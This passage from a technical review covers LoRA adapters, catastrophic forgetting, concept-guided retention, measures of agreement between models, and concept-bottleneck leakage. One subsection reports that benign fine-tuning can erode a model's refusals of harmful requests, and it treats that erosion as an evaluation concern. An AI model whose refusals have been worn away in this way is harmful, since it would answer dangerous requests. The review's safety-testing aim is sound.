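| LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2 / 63.5 | 35.8 / 65.2 | 15.8 / 63.7 | 58.0 / 61.6 |
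| LoRA, rank 64 | 19.6 / 62.6 | 41.7 / 63.2 | 16.3 / 62.7 | 62.4 / 60.8 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4 / 61.7 | 49.8 / 63.1 | 20.2 / 61.6 | 62.5 / 59.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.3 / 54.5 | 47.0 / 51.2 | 29.3 / 61.8 | 64.2 / 59.0 |

Higher ranks learned more and forgot more, so a developer can choose the rank to balance learning against forgetting. For code, though, rank 256 beat full fine-tuning on both measures, scoring slightly higher on HumanEval and keeping 12 more points on the general tests.

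LoRA had no such advantage in mathematics. On mathematical web pages, full fine-tuning learned much more than LoRA at rank 256 without forgetting more. Biderman and colleagues note that this dataset is mostly ordinary English sentences, which may be why full fine-tuning forgot less there than on the other three datasets in the table.

LoRA also mostly delays forgetting rather than preventing it. After 16 passes through the code questions, the general average had fallen to 51.7% with LoRA at rank 256 and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. On a broader mix of conversations, science and code, all the models forgot little. Full fine-tuning had forgotten less than LoRA after two passes through this mix, and had forgotten the most only by the sixth.

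These results apply more directly to concept bottleneck generators than to the model Chen and colleagues adapted. They trained for 15 million tokens, about a fifth of one pass through the code questions. They used varied text and trained the model to match the base model's own predictions. Both choices should keep forgetting low, which fits the small changes they saw with the SAE removed. Training a concept bottleneck generator is closer to Biderman and colleagues' experiments because the model learns to predict the actual text of one narrow dataset, so it could forget considerably more.

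### Low rank limits the form of a change, not its size

An update of rank 1 shows why a small adapter can have a large effect. It has the form

ΔW = s u vᵀ

where u and v are vectors of length 1 and s is a number. For an input x, it adds s(v · x)u to the output. The update can respond only to the part of the input that lies along v, and it can move the output only along u. Nothing in the definition limits s. If v · x is 0.5, the update adds a vector of length 0.1 when s is 0.2, and one of length 100 when s is 200. If most hidden states have some component along v, this one update will affect nearly every token.

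A higher rank gives the update more pairs of directions. Biderman and colleagues found that capturing 90% of the variation in the weight changes from full fine-tuning on code takes a rank 10 to 100 times higher than people usually choose for LoRA. They point out that a good low-rank solution may still exist, even though full fine-tuning doesn't usually find one.

Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, studied forgetting theoretically, using a simplified attention model in which tokens behave like interacting particles. Their analysis suggests that the model shifts fairly sharply from remembering to forgetting as the norm of the low-rank update grows, and that a second transition depends on the number of layers.

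### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues used the singular value decomposition to look for the harmful part of the update in the trained weights. This decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 terms σuvᵀ. The singular value σ gives the size of each term, and the vectors u and v are its singular vectors. The terms with the largest σ have the most influence on what the matrix does.

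Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to the directions already present in a weight matrix. LoRA often added a strong new direction that resembled none of the old ones, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call an intruder dimension. By their definition, a singular vector y of the trained matrix is an intruder if

maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are the singular vectors of the original matrix and ε is a chosen threshold.

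A vector can be unlike all the original directions even though those directions together span the whole space. For example, in a space with 4,096 dimensions, a vector with equal components along every axis has a cosine of only 1/64 with each axis.

Shuttleworth and colleagues examined Biderman and colleagues' Llama-2 models, an older Llama trained to follow instructions, and RoBERTa models trained on six classification tasks. They looked for intruders among the ten strongest directions in each matrix and found them in the Llama-2 models at ranks up to 256. Fully fine-tuned models and a mathematics model trained at rank 2048 had almost none.

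In the RoBERTa experiments, all the models reached about the same accuracy on their new tasks, but those trained with LoRA generally forgot less, as measured by the loss on a sample of RoBERTa's pretraining text. This result also counters the objection to the earlier study that LoRA might forget less simply because it learns less.

At high learning rates, however, LoRA produced many intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning did. The number of intruders and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97 across these runs and 0.59 in the Llama-2 models. The number of intruders was not significantly related to accuracy on the new task in either case.

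To test whether the intruders cause the forgetting, the researchers shrank the strongest one in each matrix after training:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ to 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. In a Llama-2 model trained on mathematics questions at rank 256, setting λ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. As a control, shrinking an original direction of similar strength made the model forget more. This is good evidence that much less of the intruder is needed for the new task than training adds.

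With α fixed at a lower value (8 instead of twice the rank), the models were just as accurate on the new task but had more intruders and forgot more. Their updates also had a much lower effective rank, meaning training had concentrated the change in fewer directions.

In another experiment, Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn and merged the adapter into the weights after each one. Models trained with LoRA lost their earlier abilities faster than fully fine-tuned models, and those with the lowest ranks lost them fastest, because every task added more intruder dimensions. A developer who repeatedly revises a concept layer could cause the same build-up by merging each new adapter into the already modified weights. It would be safer to keep the adapter separate and train each revision from the base weights. The developer can also count intruder dimensions without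 test data, and Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest choosing the model with fewer when two perform equally well on the new task.

### Restraining the update

More recent experiments support the view that LoRA's advantage depends on the setting. *Least but not Last*, a 2026 paper on where in a weight matrix an adapter should start, reports one comparison in which LoRA forgot somewhat more than full fine-tuning (forgetting scores of 6.6 and 5.3) and another in which it forgot less (0.4 and 2.7). In the first comparison, starting the adapter from the weakest directions of the original matrix reduced LoRA's score to 2.1 without lowering accuracy on the new task, which suggests that much of LoRA's forgetting is avoidable.

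Another approach penalises changes to the weights that matter most for old abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) uses a stand-in dataset to estimate which weights these are, by measuring how steeply the loss rises around their current values. In its experiments, ordinary LoRA lost a substantial part of the model's original performance, and a simple version of the penalty recovered about 4 percentage points. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting further but slowed learning.

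Both methods restrain the weights, but Kowsar, Medri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest* that a model's internal features can still drift when the weights change only in permitted directions. Their method, Concept-Guided Retention (CGR), therefore uses an SAE to restrain both the weights and the features. The SAE stays frozen and only measures how training changes the model. It never replaces the hidden state, so CGR protects abilities during fine-tuning but doesn't create a concept layer.

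### How concept-guided retention works

Before training, CGR uses the frozen model and the new task's texts to choose two sets of SAE units. The task set contains the units that most affect the task loss. To estimate a unit's effect, Kowsar and colleagues multiply its activity by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activity, then sum over each text and average over the texts. The retention set contains the units with the highest average activity outside the task set. The reasoning is that training changes the model along directions that the task's texts activate, so general-purpose units that are highly active on those texts are most at risk of damage. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers chose 256 task units and 128 retention units.

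Training then minimises

L = L_task + λ_conf L_conf + λ_anc L_anc

The confinement term L_conf penalises the part of the weight update that points outside the task units' directions:

L_conf = ‖(I − UUᵀ)BA‖²

Here the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the task units' directions, and BA is the usual LoRA update. The anchor term compares the retention units before and after adaptation:

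L_anc = average of ‖f(h_adapted) − f(h_base)‖²

where f(h) lists the activity of the retention units for a hidden state h.

Retention units can still drift when the adapter's update is confined to the task direction. Suppose the task direction is (1, 0), and a retention unit applies the weights (0.6, 0.8) to the hidden state. For the hidden state (1, 2), its activity is 2.2. If the adapter adds (3, 0), the update lies entirely along the task direction, so the confinement penalty is zero. But the unit's activity rises to 4.0, giving an anchor penalty of 1.8², or 3.24. A larger update in the same direction would cause more drift. Kowsar and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified case in which only the last layer before the SAE changes.

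### Results on Llama

For the main language experiment, Kowsar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions on about 100,000 examples of up to 512 tokens each. They read the units from a Llama Scope SAE at layer 19 of 32. To measure retention, they tested the model on three sets of factual questions, with no examples in the prompt. To measure learning, they used MT-Bench, in which another model, here Claude Opus 4.8, rates answers to conversational requests from 1 to 10.

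They combined CGR with six kinds of adapter. Four of them, LoRA-Null, CorDA, OPLoRA and SAILS, are versions of LoRA in which the update's starting point or permitted directions are chosen more carefully. AdaptFormer is a small extra network that runs beside each MLP sublayer. Each cell in the table gives the score without CGR, then with it. The base model scored 61.5% on TriviaQA, one of the three question sets, and averaged 27.0% over all three.

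| Adapter | TriviaQA | Average of three | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 27.6 → 43.5 | 17.1 → 22.6 | 5.8 → 6.2 |
| LoRA-Null | 47.0 → 55.9 | 22.1 → 24.9 | 3.5 → 3.3 |
| CorDA | 40.5 → 45.7 | 21.1 → 22.8 | 5.3 → 5.3 |
| OPLoRA | 40.2 → 51.1 | 20.6 → 24.0 | 5.7 → 5.6 |
| SAILS | 32.0 → 42.9 | 18.5 → 22.2 | 5.8 → 5.7 |
| AdaptFormer | 38.1 → 59.4 | 16.6 → 25.1 | 5.0 → 4.4 |

Ordinary LoRA cut the model's TriviaQA score by more than half, and CGR restored nearly half of the loss. AdaptFormer had the largest gain, ending 2 points below the base model, but its MT-Bench score fell by 0.65. Each model's MT-Bench score comes from one training run, while the retention scores are averages over three, so the smaller MT-Bench differences may be noise.

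Most of the average gain comes from TriviaQA. Ordinary LoRA raised the scores on the other two sets of factual questions, from 7.9% to 11.1% and from 11.6% to 12.4%. A model that had lost much of its factual knowledge would be unlikely to improve on them, so part of the drop on TriviaQA may come from a change in how the model words its answers rather than from lost knowledge.

The choice of concepts also mattered little on Llama. When Kowsar and colleagues anchored randomly chosen units instead of the selected ones, LoRA's TriviaQA score fell from 43.5% to 43.4%, and the average fell by half a point. Anchoring every active unit gave 42.1%. The method clearly helps, but the language results give little evidence that it does so by finding the right concepts.

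### Concept drift and retention

The evidence for selecting concepts is better in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Kowsar and colleagues trained it on ten image-classification tasks and measured its accuracy on four other datasets. LoRA alone lowered average accuracy on those four datasets from 82.6% to 74.1%, and adding CGR raised it to 80.2%. CGR improved retention for all 60 combinations of task and adapter, but it sometimes lowered accuracy on the new task. With LoRA, for example, it lowered accuracy at recognising house numbers from 89.4% to 85.8%.

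The researchers also tested the parts of CGR separately on a task of identifying aircraft types. The table shows how well the model could still classify CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 categories.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| LoRA | 53.1 |
| LoRA with confinement only | 66.3 |
| LoRA with anchor only | 66.2 |
| LoRA with both | 72.0 |
| LoRA with both, random units anchored | 69.2 |
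| LoRA forced entirely into the task directions | 43.8 |

Forcing the update entirely into the task directions left the model worse than unrestricted LoRA did. This supports the argument that an update can do harm even when its direction is restricted.

Kowsar and colleagues found that, across many CLIP runs, retention tended to be lower when the anchored units drifted more, with correlations of −0.63 on aircraft, −0.70 on birds and −0.87 on textures. But some of these models were trained with the anchor, which reduces drift by design, and others without it, so some of the correlation may come from other differences between the two groups.

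The researchers also switched off the retention units in trained models, which lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen active units lowered it very little. This shows that the model uses the retention units, but it is less clear that their meaning matters, because they are also the most active units. On the aircraft and bird tasks, they accounted for about 53% of all SAE activity, compared with under 4% for a random set. A fairer control would match the two sets by activity as well as number.

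A developer could add the same anchor when adapting the layers before an inserted SAE. That would limit how far the units drift from their labels, but it might also prevent some of the changes that help the SAE represent the hidden state. Kowsar and colleagues did not test this.

### Abilities that the concept-layer studies left out

Chen and colleagues tested general ability only with MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. MMLU and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests, so a model only has to rank the correct option above the others. A concept layer can distort the model's probabilities quite a lot without changing that ranking.

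Occasional mistakes do more harm in longer tasks, because a model that writes a program or works through a proof builds on its own earlier output, and one mistake can ruin the result. If a concept layer added a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, independently of the other steps, the model would get through a 50-step task without such a mistake only about 60% of the time. The same fault would hardly affect scores on a test with one-step answers.

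Wang and colleagues did test multi-step mathematics, but only after removing the SAE. They could learn much more by rerunning the same six tests with the SAE in place. None of the four studies in the first table tested code writing, although HumanEval would be easy to add for any of the larger text generators. The average loss gap is a poor substitute because one wrong bracket or variable name can make a program fail, and Chen and colleagues' adapter raised the loss on 37% of tokens while lowering the average.

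Long documents raise a different difficulty because a model may need an exact name or number from many pages earlier, which it has to carry forward in its hidden states. An SAE with 50 active units may preserve the general subject but lose that detail. The rank-8 adapter for long-document attention mentioned earlier shows that researchers can train on the KL objective with 64,000-token documents, but that model had no concept layer.

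Tool use, in which a model calls a search engine or runs a program, combines these difficulties. The model must produce text in an exact format, read the result and continue over many steps. Chen and colleagues' Gemma models appear to be the pretrained versions, without the instruction tuning that usually teaches tool use. They trained the adapter on a random sample of the Pile, which contains some code but probably very few tool calls, so the KL objective would barely train the adapter to preserve this ability.

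## Does the adapted model still behave like the original?

If the base model and the adapted model each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, they can give the same answer to anywhere from 40 to all 100 of them. Suppose the base model gets questions 1 to 70 right and the adapted model gets questions 31 to 100 right. They agree only on questions 31 to 70, because on each of the other 60 one model is right and the other is wrong. They would agree on all 100 if they missed the same 30 questions and gave the same wrong answers.

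The range of possible agreement between two models is narrower when their accuracy is higher. Bidusa and Markovitch note that two models with 90% accuracy can still disagree on 20% of their predictions. Chen and colleagues report MMLU scores for Gemma-2-9B of 70.0% for the base model and 65.7% for the adapted model with its SAE, so the two could agree on anywhere from 35.7% to 95.7% of the questions. The KL objective probably keeps agreement near the top of that range, but benchmark averages can't confirm it.

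### Ways to compare two models

| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Top-token agreement | How often both models rank the same token first | Changes in probability that leave the top token in place |
| KL divergence per token | The two full distributions, averaged over positions | Whether a few positions account for most of the average |
| Answer flips | How often one model is right and the other wrong | Changes from one wrong answer to another |
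| Free-running text | What each model writes from the same prompt | Whether different wording means a different answer |

Top-token agreement and KL divergence can lead to quite different conclusions about how much a model has changed. In the earlier toy example, an SAE's distortion changed the probabilities of "cat", "dog" and "car" from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.437, 0.324 and 0.240. "Cat" is still the most likely token, so top-token agreement is perfect, but the KL divergence is 0.12 nats. A user who samples from the distribution would get "cat" much less often, even though always taking the top token would give the same result as before.

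Real adapters can have this effect. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), LoRA training on Arabic spread out the answer probabilities of models that were already well calibrated, with almost no gain in accuracy. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) uses a measure that detects some of these changes. It compares each model's 25 most likely tokens, dividing the number of tokens in both lists by the number in either. If the lists share 20 tokens, the overlap is 20/30, or 0.67.

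Measures of free-running text can also miss differences between the models. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) scores the old and new models' summaries against a reference summary and subtracts one score from the other. If both summaries score 0.4, the difference is zero, even if one covers the first half of a conversation and the other covers the second half. To measure agreement, a tester would also have to compare the two summaries with each other.

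### Flips in compressed models

Much of the early evidence on answer flips comes from compression methods such as quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Developers used to judge compressed models mainly by benchmark accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six quantization schemes on seven tasks and found that accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Only one scheme, which kept 8-bit weights, produced a negligible number of flips.

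Gains and losses nearly cancel even though most of the options a wrong answer could change to are also wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this through the margin, the difference in probability between a model's best and second-best options. A small disturbance can swap two options only if their probabilities are close, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so they change more often. On MMLU, the average margin of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit quantization scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

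Suppose a model with those rates answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly before adaptation. After adaptation, 30 of those answers become wrong, and 53 of the 400 wrong answers change. If a third of those 53 change to the right option, the model gains 18 right answers. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong.

The same cancellation affects the loss gap. Dutta and colleagues point out that perplexity depends on the average log-probability of the correct tokens, so adding symmetric noise to those log-probabilities leaves perplexity unchanged, however large the noise. The loss gap can therefore be small even when individual log-probabilities have risen or fallen a lot.

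### From divergence to changed decisions

Dutta and colleagues proposed reporting KL divergence and flips together, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU. But it is hard to tell from a KL value how many outputs changed. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured KL divergence and flips on 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. She ran each copy and its original over the same text and counted the positions where the top token changed.

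If a disturbance shifts the logits by a small amount ε, the gap between the two leading tokens also changes in proportion to ε. KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so it grows only with ε². The share of changed tokens therefore grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence:

share changed ≈ κ√KL

Halving the KL divergence removes only about 29% of the changes in the top token. The factor κ also ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and kinds of text, so a divergence of 0.01 nats could mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of top tokens changed.

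Total variation is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, which is 0.23 in the toy example. Averaged over a text, it was close to the share of changed top tokens, with a median ratio of 1.05, though the relationship was less reliable for code. Almeida Felicio did not test concept layers, so the exact ratios may not apply, but the square-root argument should hold for any small change to the logits.

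### Flips after fine-tuning

Compression is meant to leave a model's answers unchanged, whereas fine-tuning is usually meant to improve some of them, so a net score is even less informative for fine-tuning. *Shared Context Candidate Scoring with Jointly Adapted Readout Networks* (2026) compares a model that has only an adapter with a successor that adds a new output network trained jointly with the adapter. On 5,112 questions, the successor corrected 551 of the earlier model's errors but lost 164 of its right answers, or about 5%. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points, while 14% of the answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

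A reader couldn't work out those losses from the two accuracy scores. As *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) notes, the change in accuracy is

Δ = 100(G − L)/N

where G is the number of answers gained, L the number lost and N the number of questions. Many pairs of G and L give the same Δ.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted gains and losses separately for almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 benchmarks. Training models to follow instructions generally caused substantial gains in mathematics and low to moderate losses, which were largest in culture and general knowledge. They argue that knowledge is not interchangeable, because remembering one president does not make up for forgetting another.

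They also subtract the flips that guessing would produce. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, the expected share of right answers lost by chance is

(1 − a₀)/(k − 1) × (1 − a₁)

where a₀ and a₁ are its accuracy before and after training and k is the number of options. With four options and 70% accuracy both times, this comes to 3% lost by chance, and the same formula gives 3% gained.

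This correction suits a test of knowledge better than a test of whether two models behave alike. If the base model always guesses B on some question and the adapted model always guesses C, neither has lost any knowledge, but an application that uses the answer will behave differently. Echterhoff and colleagues similarly argue for counting changes between wrong answers, because users learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes. In Dutta and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, counting these changes raised the number of flips by about 20% to 40%.

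LoRA may limit changes in the model's behavior, but the evidence is thin. On a chemistry task, *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) found a much smaller KL divergence per token from the original model with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. In one experiment, *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) found that full fine-tuning kept higher accuracy on a reference task than LoRA did, but it cautions that higher accuracy alone doesn't show that a model changed less.

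### Disagreement without an adapter

Some disagreement appears even when nobody has changed the model. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested an unmodified 8-billion-parameter Qwen model three times on GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, and its scores had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Numerical precision also contributes. In Almeida Felicio's experiments with 16-bit numbers, two tokens tied exactly for the highest score at a median of 1.16% of positions, so an arbitrary rule decided between them.

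A tester can estimate this noise by comparing the base model with itself. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers restarted the model, changed the software that runs it and varied the batch size. They then counted only the flips beyond those caused by these changes.

Test results also depend on how the tester reads out the model's answers. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model with a new classification layer. The model scored 90.8% on HellaSwag through that layer, but 59.2% through its original output head. A test of whether a model with a concept layer agrees with the original should therefore read answers from the output that people will use.

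### Rare inputs

An average over ordinary text gives little weight to rare situations. Suppose the base model begins its reply to a certain kind of request with a refusal 99% of the time, and the adapted model only 1%. If we treat refusing and complying as the only two options, the KL divergence at the start of the reply is 4.5 nats. If one position in a thousand is like this, these positions add only 0.0045 nats to the average, even though the model's behaviour on those requests has almost completely reversed.

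Two adapted models can have the same average divergence from the original even if one changed slightly at every position and the other changed a lot at only a few. The tester can tell these cases apart by reporting the largest divergences as well as the mean, and by testing important kinds of input separately. But a large divergence doesn't always mean a serious change. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a study of compressed models in which high divergence tended to occur where the original model was already uncertain about the next token.

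### Long texts

Most comparisons of probabilities use teacher forcing, in which both models read the same fixed text and predict the next token at each position. Even if a model would have chosen a different word, it makes its next prediction from the fixed text. In actual use, each model continues from the words it chose, so differences between the models build up.

If two models choose different top tokens at 1% of positions, and each disagreement is independent of the others, they have a 37% chance of writing the same first 100 tokens and less than a 1% chance of writing the same first 500. Many differences will be harmless, such as "big" instead of "large", but others will change a number or a step in an argument, after which the two texts may have little in common.

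Dutta and colleagues found that 12% to 30% of answers flipped on GSM8K, where the model works through several steps, but only 2% to 4% on the short factual questions of TriviaQA. Answer length may not fully explain the difference, because flips were also more common on harder tasks. In a conversation test, compressed models with many flips gave noticeably worse replies than the originals, despite similar benchmark accuracy. Almeida Felicio's study leaves out how changed tokens affect later text, so her ratios can't be used to predict how many finished answers will change.

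*Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) comes closer to actual use by measuring drift on text the models write themselves. The trained model and the base model each write a reply, and both models are then run over each saved reply. The main measure is the KL divergence along the trained model's own text, weighted by the trained model's probabilities. This exposes passages that the trained model readily writes but the base model would hardly ever produce. The paper reports the result per token and per reply. A divergence that looks small per token can be large over a whole reply, since 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

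### Refusals

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, call this a critical failure because most developers who cause it are probably unaware of it. They also found that seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up can cause surprising variation in safety results.

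More recent results for LoRA are mixed. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), standard LoRA training on harmless data made an 8-billion-parameter Llama refuse substantially fewer harmful requests. After training on general instructions, the model refused only 60.5% to 65.5% of them, depending on the test set. The paper proposes a competing method, so independent tests of the LoRA baseline would be useful.

In a broader test, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models with LoRA on harmless tasks and gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. For each of four tasks with checkable answers, they reported results for the most accurate version of each model. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of harmful responses was 5.1% before fine-tuning and between 3.6% and 7.8% afterward, depending on the task. For a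 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share fell from 27.0% to between 5.2% and 14.2% on three tasks, but rose to 48.7% on the fourth.

That last figure is misleading because the automatic judge marked many meaningless replies as unsafe. The task had trained the model to answer with a single letter, and it often answered dangerous requests the same way. Even when the replies made sense, the conclusion could depend on the test. After training on mathematics, the Llama model looked safer than the original on one collection of requests and less safe on another.

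Accuracy on the new task also can't show whether the adapted model still behaves like the original. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) trained LoRA models that differed in how much weight the loss gave to different kinds of token. Even among models with matched task accuracy, refusals had weakened by different amounts.

The concept-layer studies don't appear to have compared refusals before and after adaptation. Chen and colleagues' KL objective may preserve refusals as poorly as it preserves tool use, because their training text probably contains few requests that the base model would refuse. The risk of losing refusals seems greater for Sun and colleagues' generators, which aren't trained to match the base model at all. Anyone who adapts a chat model should give both versions the same unsafe requests and compare each pair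 of replies, checking that they make sense before judging whether they are safe.

### Which model does an explanation describe?

If an adapter changes the layers before a concept layer, the concept layer reads the adapted model's representations, which may differ from the base model's for the same text. The size of the difference depends partly on the size of the update. In *The Geometric Canary* (2026), raising the initial scale of rank-8 adapters from 0.001 to 0.1 increased one measure of change in a model's representations from 0.06% to 44.2%.

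If training changes only the layers after the concept layer, each concept unit keeps the same value on any given text. This is true of Chen and colleagues' JumpReLU experiments and of Bidusa and Markovitch's first concept layer. However, the model may use that value differently. In the earlier toy bottleneck, the "animal" unit had a value of 0.9 and added 1.8 to the logit for "cat". If training reduced its weight from 2 to 0.5, the unit would add only 0.45, but its value would still be 0.9, so an auditor who checked only the value would miss the change.

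*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. It measured how much each attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention sublayer, affected the model's tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer. Seven of the ten most important early heads were the same in both models. But the ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Instruction tuning changes a model much more than a short LoRA run does, so an adapter may have a smaller effect.

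The concept layer's readings also apply to the base model only when both models process the same text. Once the adapted model generates a different word, its readings come from a passage that the base model would not have written. With several concept layers, adapting the model's layers after the first concept layer changes the input to the later concept layers. Bidusa and Markovitch therefore calculate the directions for their second concept layer from the already adapted model, so that layer's readings describe the adapted model from the start.

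Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing a model may be unacceptable when the aim is to interpret the original. But they argue that inserting an SAE already changes the model's predictions, and that the adapter brings them closer to the base model's. This is a good reason to prefer the adapted model to an unadapted one with the same SAE, but it doesn't show that an explanation of the adapted model also applies to the base model without an SAE.

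Developers can avoid the problem by deploying the adapted model in place of the original. The explanation then describes the model people use, even if its answers differ from the original's. The developer has to test the adapted model's abilities and refusals as if it were a new release, and existing applications may need changes. The concept layer also has to stay in place, because removing it would change the model again. The developer should check explanations against the deployed model's own outputs. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that fine-tuning models to predict their own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so accuracy on the original training targets overstated how well the models predicted their new behaviour.

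The other option is to keep the original in service and study the adapted model in its place. This suits an auditor who has access to a deployed model's weights but can't change what the company has deployed. The auditor needs to measure the two models' agreement on the kinds of input under investigation, because an overall figure may overstate it. People often want explanations for mistakes and borderline decisions. In Dutta and colleagues' compressed models, those were the answers most likely to change, because their margins were small. If the same is true of adapted models, they will be least reliable as stand-ins on the cases auditors most want to understand.

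Because a LoRA adapter can be switched off, the auditor can run the model with and without it on every input and set aside the explanations where the outputs differ. This roughly doubles the computation and misses cases where the two versions give the same answer for different reasons. To test for those cases, the auditor could change the same direction in both versions' hidden states and check whether their outputs change in similar ways.

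## Do the concepts carry the prediction and mean what they say?

An adapted model can keep its benchmark scores and agree with the base model on nearly every input, yet still give misleading explanations. A concept unit may carry information beyond what its label describes, which is called leakage, or most of the information may reach the output through a residual channel instead of the named units. Both faults tend to raise accuracy, so benchmark scores can't reveal them.

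### A hidden code in one unit

Suppose a classifier has to separate business articles from technology articles, and its only concept unit is "mentions a company". Every article in both classes mentions a company, so the unit's correct value is always 1 and it should be useless for the task. During joint training, however, the unit settles at 0.91 on business articles and 0.93 on technology articles. The output layer then computes a score for "technology":

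500 × (value − 0.92)

The score is −5 for business articles and +5 for technology articles, which gives the right class a probability of 0.993.

A reader will take both 0.91 and 0.93 next to "mentions a company" to mean yes, but the difference between them can encode the label to be predicted. The concept loss barely penalizes this. It averages 0.08344 nats, compared with 0.08338 for a constant output of 0.92, while the prediction loss falls from 0.693 nats to 0.007. A single unit needs a weight of 500 to do this, which might look suspicious, but 200 units with the same small difference would need a weight of only 2.5 each.

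ROC-AUC, a standard measure of concept accuracy, would not detect the problem either. It is the chance that a unit gives a higher value to a text with the concept than to a text without it. If articles that mention no company get values near 0, the leaking unit has a perfect ROC-AUC of 1. An intervention does expose the code. If a user confirms that a business article mentions a company by raising the value from 0.91 to 1, the score jumps from −5 to +40, so the model now classifies the article as technology.

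Rounding the value to 0 or 1 before the output layer would remove this particular code. The output layer can also be trained on the correct concept labels instead of the unit's own values. It then receives a 1 for every article, so there are no differences for it to learn from. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) trained small text generators this way in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. But an output layer trained this way never learns to handle the mistakes that the concept units make in use.

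### Concepts with nonsense names

Some designs can use meaningless concepts without losing accuracy. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues built image classifiers whose concepts were random strings, such as "hboxpfschan", or terms associated with Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes". Both kinds scored above 85% on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories.

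The cause is simple algebra. These classifiers turn an image into a feature vector f(x), multiply it by one matrix to get the concept values, and multiply those by another matrix to get the class scores. Two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to one:

W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x)

Suppose two features have the values 3 and 1. The "jurisprudentes" unit adds them to give 4, and the "fifth" unit subtracts them to give 2. If a class depends on the first feature, the output layer can recover that feature by adding half of each unit, 2 + 1 = 3, whatever the units are called. With enough independent units, the output layer can undo whatever the concept layer did. Bidusa and Markovitch's language model has the same weakness, since its predictions depend only on the space that the concept directions span.

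Tapli and colleagues propose three remedies, all for image classifiers. One puts a non-linear step inside the part of the network that computes the concepts, so that the two matrices no longer collapse into one. They report that accuracy then reflects how relevant the concepts are. The non-linear step doesn't rule out leakage in general, because it would not remove the code of 0.91 and 0.93.

Another remedy is to check the concept list before training. A separate model that compares images with text scores every image against every concept. After standardising the scores, Tapli and colleagues use softmax to turn them into shares and then compute the entropy:

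H = −Σ c log c

Low entropy means an image activates only a few concepts strongly, which Tapli and colleagues treat as a sign of a suitable concept list. If one of four concepts gets 0.85 and the others get 0.05 each, the entropy is 0.59. If all four get 0.25, it is 1.39. They also compute entropy for each class, because a concept can be visible in an image without being relevant to the task. Neither measure can show that a label is correct, since a unit can respond selectively to something other than what its label names.

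The last remedy is meant to recover lost accuracy without adding a residual channel of unnamed units. It trains the output layer partly to copy the scores of an ordinary classifier that uses the same features. However, this may teach the output layer to exploit any leakage already in the concept values.

Tapli and colleagues also argue that researchers should routinely compare relevant concept lists with irrelevant ones. The same comparison would be easy to run on text, for instance with CB-LLM classifiers.

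### Why a wider residual channel weakens the explanation

Named concepts rarely determine the next token. After "The dog's name was", units for animals and families may be active, but either "Max" or "Bella" could still come next. The model computes its concept values from the hidden state, so they can't contain more information about the next token than the hidden state does, and they usually contain much less.

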